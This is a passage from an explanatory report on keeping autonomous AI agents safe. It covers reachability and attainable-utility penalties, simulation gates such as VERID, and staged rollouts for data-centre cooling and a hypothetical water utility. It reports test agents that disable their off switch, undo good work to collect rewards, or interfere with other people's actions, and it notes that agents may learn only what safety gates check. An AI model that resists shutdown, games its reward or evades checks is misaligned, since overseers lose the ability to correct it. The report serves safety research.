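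According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope that it will reveal something about human intelligence, make up for human error, or help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even a very capable system should remain under some human control, and they see no clear benefit in removing it. Their reply is convincing wherever a limited agent could do the same work. It is less convincing for discoveries that need an action nobody thought to permit, although the agent could still ask for permission.

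*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. To stop its answers from becoming a way of influencing events, people could ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist.

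Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could still design experiments, because good predictions show which trial would be most informative. A standard way to calculate this is:

information gained = *H*(before) − expected *H*(after)

Here *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. If a leak is equally likely to be in the north or the south main, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A trial that gives the same reading either way gains nothing. One that points to the correct main 90 percent of the time leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.53 bits. The calculation needs no agent, but it doesn't account for harm, and the most informative trial might be to shut the south main, which also supplies the hospital.

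An operator using a non-agentic system still needs someone to carry out each trial, and a discharge is just as irreversible when a person opens the outlet. People who review each proposal may catch bad ones, but the experiments can then go only as fast as the reviews. If a robot automatically runs the highest-scoring trial and sends back the result, the robot and the predictor together form an autonomous experimenter, even if the predictor has no goals. A non-agentic design removes the danger of a system scheming to get its way, but mistakes about pipes and rivers can still happen.

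Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability of harm from each proposed action and block the action if the probability was too high. This could suit the water network, but the estimates would have to be very accurate when the harms are rare. For irreversible actions, the guardrail would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from the 1 in 14,000 that the utility needs. In 2025 the Scientist AI was still a research plan, so its designers could not yet show that it would be this accurate.

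Other researchers accept autonomy within limits. Aspuru-Guzik argues that a laboratory should define where an agent may act instead of giving it unrestricted control of the hardware, and King defines an AI Scientist as having "a specified degree of autonomy". The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues prefer systems that keep some human control, and Bengio and colleagues list narrower knowledge, fewer available actions and shorter planning horizons as ways to make agents safer.

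Bounded autonomy has the best practical evidence of the three positions, but that evidence comes from low-stakes work. The approach also depends on the operator choosing the right limits, enforcing them outside the agent and controlling who can change them. Toronto enforced its limits well but failed to control who could change them. Its work hardly tested whether the limits were right, because almost any choice of wells would have been safe.

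The choices people should keep for themselves may also change as models improve. King thinks that humans are still better at identifying which questions are important, but that justifies having humans set the goal only as long as it remains true. The water utility has a more lasting reason to set the goal itself, because doing so means deciding how much disruption residents should put up with for lower bills. Residents can hold the utility, but not the agent, to account for that decision.

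## Building systems that avoid steps they cannot take back

Software limits stop the water agent from doing what somebody thought to forbid. Between 2012 and 2021, several research groups tried to make agents avoid permanent damage that nobody had listed. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, and tested their methods in simulation. Agents built on language models have since overtaken most of those systems, but some newer safety checks borrow the same ideas.

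### How a reinforcement-learning agent explores

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its current state, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. To find out which actions do this, it has to try unfamiliar ones. A well-known method, R-MAX, encourages this by adding a bonus, as large as the biggest possible reward, to any action whose results the agent can't yet predict well.

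Proofs that exploration methods learn efficiently usually assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes an ergodic world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". In such a world, a bad trial wastes only time. The assumption holds for a video game that restarts after each loss, but not for a helicopter that can't recover from a crash.

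The proofs no longer apply without ergodicity, and the agent can learn less by exploring boldly, because one bad step may end the exploration. The bonus, like a reward for novelty, would push the water agent towards the pressures that engineers have always avoided.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore freely, but only with plans that keep a way back. Suppose someone recalls the agent at time *T*. A plan is "δ-safe" if there is a return plan for which

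P(the agent gets home after a recall at time *T*) ≥ δ

This probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. A single return plan has to work in every version of the world the agent thinks possible, so it isn't enough to know that some way back exists. For example, an agent has no safe way back if opening one of two valves will refill a district's water pipes, opening the other will flood a street, and it can't tell which is which.

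Checking the rule exactly is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The condition takes the agent's average prediction and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. Every plan that meets it is δ-safe, but it also rules out some δ-safe plans. In one small test, the agent had a 20 percent chance of being unable to return, but the calculation put the chance at 40 percent.

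Moldovan and Abbeel's main experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars made from real height measurements. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. They measured how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Uncertainty removed |
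|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, and even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much as it did. When the researchers left out the allowance for uncertainty and relied on the average prediction alone, the rover did as badly as with no rule, even at a δ of 0.98.

The operator has to choose δ, and a high value can be less cautious than it looks. If the water agent made a new plan each day with a 0.98 chance of return, and the risks were independent, the chance of returning every day for thirty days would be 0.98^30, or about 55 percent.

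### Learning to reset

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs an explicit set of beliefs about the world, and their largest grid had only 5,000 squares. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead had the agent learn the way back from experience. The agent learns a forward policy that does the task together with a reset policy that puts everything back for the next attempt.

The reset policy also learns a score, *Q*reset(*s*, *a*), for how well it could reset after action *a* in state *s*. The agent aborts the attempt before taking an action if

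*Q*reset(*s*, *a*) < *Q*min

The reset policy then takes over. If it earns a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the score is the probability of success. For example, if the utility set *Q*min at 0.9, the water agent could make a small pressure change if the reset policy had a 0.97 chance of restoring the old pressure, but would abort before a large change if that chance were 0.6. As the reset policy improves, the agent can safely try more.

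The score is least reliable in unfamiliar states, where it matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained up to 50 versions of the score from different random starting points. In the most cautious setting, the agent aborts if any version falls below the threshold.

The researchers measured success by the number of "hard resets", when someone other than the agent has to put things right. A simulated arm that pushed a puck learned a little more slowly than usual but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah running on top of a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as usual and earned a higher reward, because it wasted less time at the bottom. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without slowing the agent down.

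As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. That makes the method a poor fit for R4 actions, where the first mistake is already permanent. The method also counts every hard reset as equally bad, whether a robot has broken a glass or pushed a block out of reach.

Outside a simulator, it can also be hard to tell whether a reset has worked. A simulator can compare the new state with the old one exactly, but the water agent must rely on imprecise sensors.

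### Penalising lost options

A strict rule against irreversible steps would forbid some useful tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead, so the agent can take a permanent step if the task is worth it:

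total reward = task reward − β × *d*

Here *d* measures the side effects and β sets how much they count. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to a chosen comparison state, called the baseline. The penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so after the first vase the agent had no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Relative reachability counts how many states have become harder to reach:

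*d* = (1 ÷ |*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *x*) − *R*(current; *x*), 0), summed over every state *x*

|*S*| is the number of states, and *R*(*y*; *x*) says how easily the agent can get from *y* to *x*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose an agent stands to the left of a vase and earns a reward for reaching the right side. It can walk around the vase or walk straight through and break it. There are four possible states, and the baseline is the state that results if the agent does nothing.

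| State | *R* after doing nothing | *R* after walking around | *R* after walking through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent right, vase whole | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty *d* | 0 | 0 | (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5 |

Walking around the vase incurs no penalty because the agent can still reach all four states, including the ones where it breaks the vase later. If walking through gives a reward of 10 and walking around gives 9 because it takes more energy, the agent walks around when β is above 2. At a β of 4, for example, walking through is worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8, which is less than the 9 for walking around.

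Another version also counts distance by multiplying *R* by a number such as 0.9 for each move needed. If each crossing is one move, the penalty is 0.475 for walking through and 0.0475 for walking around, so even a harmless move carries a small penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in a grid world where taking the shortest path permanently traps a box in a corner. An agent with no penalty and an agent with the older all-or-nothing measure both took that path. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path and pushed the box somewhere it could still be moved.

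Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation is impractical beyond grid worlds because it compares every state with every other. For example, the nearly 10 million combinations of settings for ten water valves would give about 95 trillion pairs to compare.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid comparing all those pairs. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

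penalty = λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)| ÷ Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, nothing)

*Qᵢ* is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after an action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the water agent could achieve three extra goals to degrees of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 if it did nothing now. Draining a reservoir would change these to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The sizes of the changes add up to 0.8, and dividing by the original total of 2.0 gives 0.4. Multiplying by the researchers' usual λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.27.

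The agent is penalized for its gain on the third goal as well as its loss on the first. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue most goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that.

The extra goals can be random. Spilled paint interferes with many goals for a factory floor, so an agent that keeps a few random goals achievable will often protect the ones its designers forgot to mention. In one of the grid worlds, five random goals were enough.

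The researchers compared three kinds of agent on five small tests.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
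| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The table makes relative reachability look worse than it is. The version tested used a different baseline and penalised only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with their baseline and penalty. Attainable utility's perfect score also came from an agent with an exact model of its world, and a version without such a model disabled the off switch.

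*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earns points by building or removing patterns of cells and can damage other, fragile patterns in the process. This time the agent had a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
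|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 28 percent | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75 percent | About the same |
| Building among more fragile patterns | 63 percent | Lower |
| Building while other cells spread at random | 39 percent | 111 percent |

In these results, caution didn't always reduce performance, but its benefit varied a lot between tasks. The researchers also scored the agents on the same game levels used to train them. They had to set the penalty carefully, because a strong enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

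This kind of penalty affects how the agent behaves after training. The agent can still make expensive mistakes during training, so an operator who wants to train it on live equipment would need a separate safeguard.

### The baseline problem

All these penalties compare the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

If the baseline is the state the agent started in, which is the obvious choice, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make and so has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and agents with either a relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty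 scored 0.8. An agent managing a water system with this baseline might try to stop a crew from replacing a worn-out pump.

One remedy, which Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017, is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi either way, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counted as a side effect. The agent therefore lifted the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. With a relative reachability penalty that counted distance, the agent scored 0, against 0.98 with no penalty. The simplest version avoided the problem, because lifting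 a vase is reversible and so carried no penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, a comparison they call the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent is penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. On its own, this method misses delayed harm. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized. Simulating what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, then comparing the results, fixes this.

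*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that this baseline also removes an agent's reason to undo its effects when doing so would be useful. In an example taken from a 2020 paper by Krakovna and others, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind could then knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to do so.

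One proposed remedy is to return to the baseline where the agent never acted, but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the result of its task lasts. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to make the agent protect the result may also outweigh the harm done in achieving it. Some tasks also have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that the problem was unsolved.

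Doing nothing can be dangerous. A car will crash on a winding road if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent judged against that outcome would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Experts can instead define a safe default, such as following the road, but doing this for every task is hard. It is easier for a water utility than for most operators, because the utility already has a pumping schedule that worked before the agent arrived. Comparing the agent's effects with that schedule makes more sense than comparing them with leaving the pumps at their current speeds, which might overfill one reservoir and empty another overnight.

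Some systems are so sensitive that almost any action changes a great deal. The agent is then penalized heavily for almost anything it does, so it does nothing, and if the designer weakens the penalty, it no longer prevents real damage. Describing the world in less detail can help. The water agent, for example, could track average pressure in each district instead of pressure at every tap. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because small disturbances can grow until they affect the averages too. They argue that someone still has to specify which changes are harmful, although the penalties were meant to spare designers much of that work.

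### Judging reversibility without a model

Several of these methods also need a good model of the world. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that judging whether an action is reversible seems to require a working knowledge of physics that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents lack.

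*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes a way around this, which is to learn from the order of events. If two events always happen in the same order, something irreversible probably lies between them. A program can learn this from recordings of an agent's behaviour, without anyone labelling them. It looks at pairs of states from the same recording and learns to predict which came first. For an action that leads from state *s* to state *s*′, the estimate of reversibility is

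φ = P(*s* comes after *s*′, given that both appear)

In the water network's records, a valve might be open after a closure about as often as before one, which gives a φ of about 0.5 for closing it. A burst pipe never repairs itself, so φ for bursting it is 0.

The agent can use the estimate either to penalise actions with a φ below a threshold, which steers exploration towards reversible steps, or to reject those actions outright and pick again. In simple simulated tasks, agents learned to avoid all failures and side effects, even without being told the reward. The method also helped in Sokoban, a puzzle where pushing a box against the wrong wall can make the level impossible to finish.

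The estimate depends on what the recordings contain. If the utility always opens a certain valve in spring and closes it in autumn, a month of records could make opening it look permanent. A pipe that has never burst won't appear as a risk. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging only within a fixed stretch of time and for applying one threshold to every situation. It replaces the estimate with a running measure of how often the agent gets back to where it was within a chosen number of steps, and adds a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier state after a bad move. Rollback is much harder outside software.

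*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar estimate to detect when the agent may be stuck in an irreversible state, so that the agent can ask a person for help.

### From simulated worlds to language-model agents

Penalties in the reward are of limited use to most operators today, because an operator who buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it with a different reward. Operators can more easily add a check on each action before the agent takes it, and this is the part of the research that has carried over to language model agents.

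POLAR, which searches for a way to undo each tool call, builds on this work. Kang and colleagues cite the learned reset policy and the order-of-events estimate as earlier ways of grading reversibility, but they replace the learned score with entries written by a person. *Can You Undo It?* cites reset policies and relative reachability as precedents for its five classes. Written entries avoid one of the main weaknesses of the learned methods, because an engineer can mark a river discharge as irreversible before the agent has ever made one. However, the check is limited by what the engineer knew and wrote down.

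Neither system compares an action with what would have happened otherwise. This avoids the baseline problem, but it also means that neither can detect when doing nothing would cause more damage. If a reservoir is about to overflow into a street, a check that tests only whether an action can be undone could block the emergency discharge that would prevent the flood. The utility would need a rule for such cases, such as calling the engineer on duty immediately.

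There is little evidence from outside simulations. The Mars study used real terrain but a simulated rover, and Eysenbach and colleagues left tests on real robots for future work. POLAR's tests used simulated customers. *Can You Undo It?* reports recovery tests on real software, though with small files and databases made for the purpose. The researchers edited four files and restored each one exactly from a saved copy. They also tested Git, a program that records versions of files, and found that its documented method for undoing a commit, or saved version, didn't fully restore the earlier state if the user had been partway through merging two versions. They had labelled that action R1, and found the exception only by carrying out the undo and comparing the states before and after.

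## Rehearsing the experiment and widening it in stages

A utility that has classified every action on paper may still not know how its pipes will respond. It can find out with little risk by rehearsing on a model, then letting the agent control a small part of the network and expanding that part only when the results justify it.

### From a model to the whole network

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence that permits the next stage |
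|---|---|---|
| Simulate | Controls a model of the system | The model reproduces past records, and the agent stays within its limits even on the worst recorded days |
| Run in parallel | Reads live data and proposes actions, while the old controls run the system | Its predictions match events, and engineers find no unsafe proposals |
| Act on a small part | Controls one district or machine | It breaks no limit, and the switch back to the old controls works |
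| Compare with a control | Takes turns with the old controls | The benefit is larger than chance or weather would explain, and no measure of harm is worse |
| Widen | Controls more parts, including harder ones | The results hold at each size |

Automatic withdrawal applies from the agent's first action. If a chosen measure passes a threshold, software returns control to the old rules without waiting for a person to decide.

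A simulation includes only what its developers put into it. Running the agent alongside the live system exposes it to real demand and faulty sensors, but its settings are never applied to the pipes, so nobody learns what effect they would have had. Finding out takes a live trial, which suits only actions the utility can undo. That rules out even a small discharge to the river.

Some operators only let AI read their data. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Aligned Data Centres is deploying AI agents across its sites as a "read-only intelligence layer". The agents look for early signs of faults and advise staff.

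Simulation can also continue after the live trial begins. A simulation gate runs each proposed action on a model of the real system before allowing it.

### VERID, a gate for a robotic laboratory

Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe a simulation gate that Google built for a laboratory robot that moves liquids. The system, VERID, works as follows:

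1. The software keeps a live digital model of the laboratory, including the position of every container, the volume in every well and the number of unused pipette tips.
2. The agent consults this model and writes a short program for one stage of the experiment, such as a series of dilutions.
3. The software copies the current model and runs the program on the copy, skipping the waiting times. This virtual run is mandatory. It looks for collisions, empty containers, overflows and similar errors.
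4. When the agent sends the program to the robot, the software checks it again, because the laboratory may have changed since the virtual run.
5. During the real run, the software records the state of the model, video, instrument readings and each line of the program against one clock.

The team tested VERID with food dye and water, using a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model as the agent. In one experiment, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent then revised its plan so that it would stir with seven tips and sample with four at a time.

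That workaround was safe for the robot but spoiled the measurements. Stirring coated the inside of the seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the samples and added about 41 percent to the smaller doses. The eighth tip stayed dry, so its samples were correct but looked 28 to 47 percent too weak compared with the others. The simulator tracked volumes but not the film of liquid left inside the tips. Repeating the experiment unchanged would have given the same wrong answer. The agent found the cause by stirring with tips two to eight instead, which made the first tip appear to be the faulty one.

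In another experiment, the agent tried to halve the concentration of dye 11 times in a row. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted it by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At 1.45 a step, the last well would be about 34 times as concentrated as planned. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching the side-view video saw that dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells, where the robot picked it up again, and that some tips were pressing against the floor and getting blocked. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed between the bottom and the top, which brought the average dilution factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

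The simulator had allowed the original program because it broke no rule about volumes or collisions. Passing the simulation gate is therefore good evidence that an action is possible, but weaker evidence that it will have the intended effect. The recording partly made up for this, but only after the run. Delley and colleagues describe individual cases and don't measure what share of faulty programs the gate catches, and a mistake with food dye does little harm.

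### Limits that software can check

A gate needs limits in a form that software can test. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. This is the set of conditions in which the system may operate, written as a list of inequalities:

*cᵢ*(*x*) ≤ 0, for every limit *i*

Here *x* describes the current state. If the water network needs at least 20 metres of pressure, one limit is *c*(*x*) = 20 − pressure, which must be zero or less. A pressure of 25 metres gives −5, which is allowed, and 18 metres gives 2, which isn't.

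The software logs each request, locks the equipment involved, simulates the change and checks it against the limits before acting, then confirms the result. The simulation has to cover the whole path because a valve change could cause a dangerous surge before settling at a safe pressure. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an AI proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The model predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, so the software blocks the request, and the AI plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. If something fails partway through, *Safe-SDL* calls for the system to abort and roll back, as a database would, but a robot can't remove catalyst it has already added to a flask.

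Another filter works during the action. Let *h* be the margin left before a limit. The filter allows only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

If the pressure is 30 metres and the minimum is 20, *h* is 10. With γ at 0.1 per minute, the pressure may then fall by at most 1 metre a minute, and at 22 metres by at most 0.2 metres a minute. If the agent requests a faster drop, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command. The guarantee holds only if the equations describe the pipes correctly and the valves can respond in time.

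*Safe-SDL* also bases a system's autonomy on its safety record. After a run without incidents, typically of hundreds of operations, the system moves from constant human monitoring to independent work within strict limits. If there is an incident or the system breaks a limit, it automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy. It can move back up only after people have found the cause and verified a fix.

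The rule for dropping seems sound, but the rule for rising is too easy for a fast agent to meet. If errors are independent, 300 operations without one give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. The water agent makes 190 setting changes a day, so it would reach 300 in under two days, and a 1 percent error rate would still mean nearly two bad changes every day. Two days is also too short to test the agent in both a drought and a frost. The evidence for the framework comes from other groups' systems, so it doesn't show how well the framework works as a whole.

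In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler gate on a real robot arm that mixes solutions. Before each action, the gate checks whether the command is properly written, fits the experiment's progress, and is physically possible. For example, it stops the arm from picking up a pH meter while still holding a test tube. If any check fails, the robot halts and the software logs the reason, which the agent uses to replan.

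Wang and colleagues had three language models bring a solution to a pH of 5. With the gate but no memory of earlier experiments, the models reached the target after 2, 15 and 1 refusals. When they could draw on notes from past trials, the refusals fell to 0, 2 and 0. These are single results for each model, so chance may explain part of the difference. Fewer refusals don't prove that the agent has become safer, because it may only have learned what the gate checks. People wrote the gate's rules, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not cover new kinds of failure. An operator should count the harmful actions that the gate allowed as well as the ones it refused.

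### Data-centre cooling since 2016

In the best-known industrial case, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began with a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. In 2016, when the system was in use, human operators decided whether to apply its recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the result, which still appears in discussions of the subject. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% figure in 2018 because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it.

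The operators learned useful things from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The software checked the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's control system then checked it against its own limits. The two checks protect against a mistake in either set of limits, though a faulty sensor could still cause both to pass an unsafe action.

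Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings for safety. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the software would turn it off automatically if the AI broke a safety limit. Control then passed smoothly to the ordinary rules, so the switch didn't disturb the cooling.

The reported improvement in the data centres' energy efficiency rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growing amount of data. But they compared the AI with the data centres' past performance instead of with ordinary controls over the same months, so other changes may have contributed.

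Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later made a better comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a similar system for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary controls ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller might still be affecting the building, and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. The ordinary controls had been improved before the trial, so savings over typical controls might be larger. Savings again rose over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler weather may have contributed.

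Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested AI control in stages at a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator first let the AI control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. The researchers saw no breach of the temperature limits in over 2,000 hours, and they report savings of 14 to 21 percent. The safety record is strong evidence for the staged approach. The savings at full scale are less certain, because the researchers compared tests run mainly in the autumn with two days of ordinary control in May.

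By 2026 the method had spread, but the evidence for it was still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2022 trials as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has fallen behind the algorithms, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings at one site may be a poor guide to savings at another. New products combine these methods. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) reports that Honeywell has introduced a platform with live digital models, simulation and agents that can coordinate actions across a building's systems. A pilot is under way on a campus of the chipmaker Nvidia.

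### How rehearsal misleads

A model can predict past data accurately and still be wrong about the effects of its own actions. Luo and colleagues trained theirs on months of records from ordinary controls, which had kept many settings the same. The model often predicted energy use from the other readings alone, without using the settings. It was accurate on those records but useless for choosing settings. The researchers caught this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect. A water utility should do the same before it trusts a month of parallel running, because a model that predicts accurately under the old schedule may still be wrong about a new one.

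A model can also miss an error because the measurement doesn't detect it. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The instrument identified substances by mass, so the system recorded a success and continued with the wrong mixture. Adding a different kind of measurement made such a mistake less likely.

Some effects take longer to appear than the trial lasts. Luo and colleagues left one control out of their experiment, the order in which the cooling machines switch on, because it could change only every few weeks. Their machines also lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and minerals build up. Alternating days between the AI and the ordinary controls can't show whether the AI speeds up this wear, because both use the same machines and the wear carries over from one day to the next. The water utility would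 have the same problem with old pipes that weaken under repeated pressure changes. It would need a similar district that the agent never controls for comparison.

A pilot run in easy conditions can make the agent look better than it is. In the 2022 trials, the AI saved more when the weather was cool and demand was low. On hot, busy days the machines ran near full capacity, which left the AI fewer choices. The researchers also paused the experiment at one site in August. Zhan and colleagues, however, found larger savings when the servers were busier. Results from quiet days may therefore overstate or understate the savings on busy ones.

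The system may behave differently at scale. In the Chinese data centre, savings tended to grow as the AI controlled more units. In a water network, expanding the trial could easily cause shortages. Suppose each district's tank draws an extra 20 litres a second when it refills, and the main that feeds the town can spare 100. If the agent refills all the tanks at the same time, when electricity is cheapest, a trial in four districts draws an extra 80 litres a second and goes well. With twelve districts, the tanks would draw an extra 240, and taps across the town could run dry.

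### A staged trial for the water agent

Suppose the town has twelve districts and the utility wants to let the AI make the 190 restorable changes a day. People keep control of the other ten actions throughout. The numbers below are examples, and a real utility would set its own from its records before the trial starts.

| Stage | Extent | Required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A year of past demand, plus a burst main and a large fire | Model within 1 metre of recorded pressure in 95 percent of readings, and no simulated pressure below 20 metres |
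| Parallel running | 30 days, or about 5,700 proposed changes | No proposal outside the limits, and no unsafe one in a random sample of 300 |
| One district | 110 days, half of them on the old schedule | Night-time flow lower by at least 3 percent, and no broken limit |
| Four districts | Eight weeks in summer, including the oldest pipes and highest taps | A similar saving, and fewer than four bursts |
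| Eight districts, then twelve | Six months, then a year | The same checks, with burst limits reset for the larger area |

The one-district stage is long because night-time flow varies. If it averages 10 litres a second and typically varies by 0.8 from night to night, the margin of error on the difference between the two schedules is

1.96 × 0.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of nights on each schedule. With 14 nights each, the margin is about 0.6 litres a second, or 6 percent, so a real saving of 3 percent could easily be luck. It takes 55 nights each to bring the margin down to 3 percent. The utility should choose the days at random and switch schedules at noon, so that the old settings have worn off by night.

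Before each expansion, engineers also simulate the agent controlling the larger area, because the four-district trial would not reveal problems with the main.

From the first live day, software outside the agent watches for these signs:

| Measure | Threshold | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at a district's highest tap | Below 20 metres in two readings in a row, five minutes apart | The district returns to the old schedule |
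| Gap between predicted and measured pressure | More than 2 metres for 30 minutes | The agent starts no new trials there |
| Sensor data | None for 10 minutes | The district returns to the old schedule |
| Night-time flow | 15 percent above similar nights, two nights running | The trial returns to the previous stage |
| Bursts in the four-district stage | A fourth burst | The trial returns to one district |

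Requiring two low pressure readings in a row prevents most false alarms. If a sensor gives a false low reading once in 1,000, a single-reading rule would trigger a false alarm about every three and a half days. Two false readings in a row would happen by chance about once in nine and a half years. A broken sensor could produce them more often, but the utility would want to know about that anyway. Waiting for a second reading can allow up to five more minutes of low pressure, so near the hospital the utility might prefer to act on a single reading and accept the false alarms.

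Operators should return to the old schedule gradually where time allows, because closing a valve suddenly can burst a pipe. If the agent causes a withdrawal, the trial resumes only after engineers have found the cause and tested a fix. If the AI model is replaced, the trial goes back to parallel running.

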